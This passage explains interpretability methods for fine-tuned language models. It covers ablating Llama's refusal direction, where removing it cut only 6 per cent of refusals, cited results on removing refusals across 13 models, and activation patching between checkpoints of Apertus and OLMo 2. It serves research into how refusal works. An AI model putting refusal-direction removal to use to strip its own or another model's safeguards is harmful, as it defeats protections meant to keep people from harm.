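Ablation gives better evidence that a model uses a direction, but a negative result is hard to interpret. After training with written answers, Llama refused every harmful test prompt, and removing its current refusal direction eliminated only 6 per cent of the refusals. The direction may have been a by-product of refusal in that copy, or refusal may have depended on several directions, any one of which could produce it alone. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite earlier work in which removing a single direction nearly eliminated refusals across 13 models, as well as later studies that found several directions or a more distributed representation. They removed only each checkpoint's own direction, so their results cannot show whether the original direction still had any influence after fine-tuning.

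Developers can also test whether a model uses information without choosing a direction, by copying activity from one checkpoint into the other. For the negated statements, Laubrock took the base version of Apertus and, halfway through the network, replaced the activity at the positions after the statement with activity from the fine-tuned version. The d′ of the answers rose from −0.87 to 4.15, which matched the fine-tuned model on the same statements. The later layers of the base model could therefore use the corrected information once they received it. In OLMo 2, copying only the activity at the statement itself, slightly earlier in the network, transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. This method shows where the difference between two checkpoints lies at a given layer, but earlier layers may have produced that difference.
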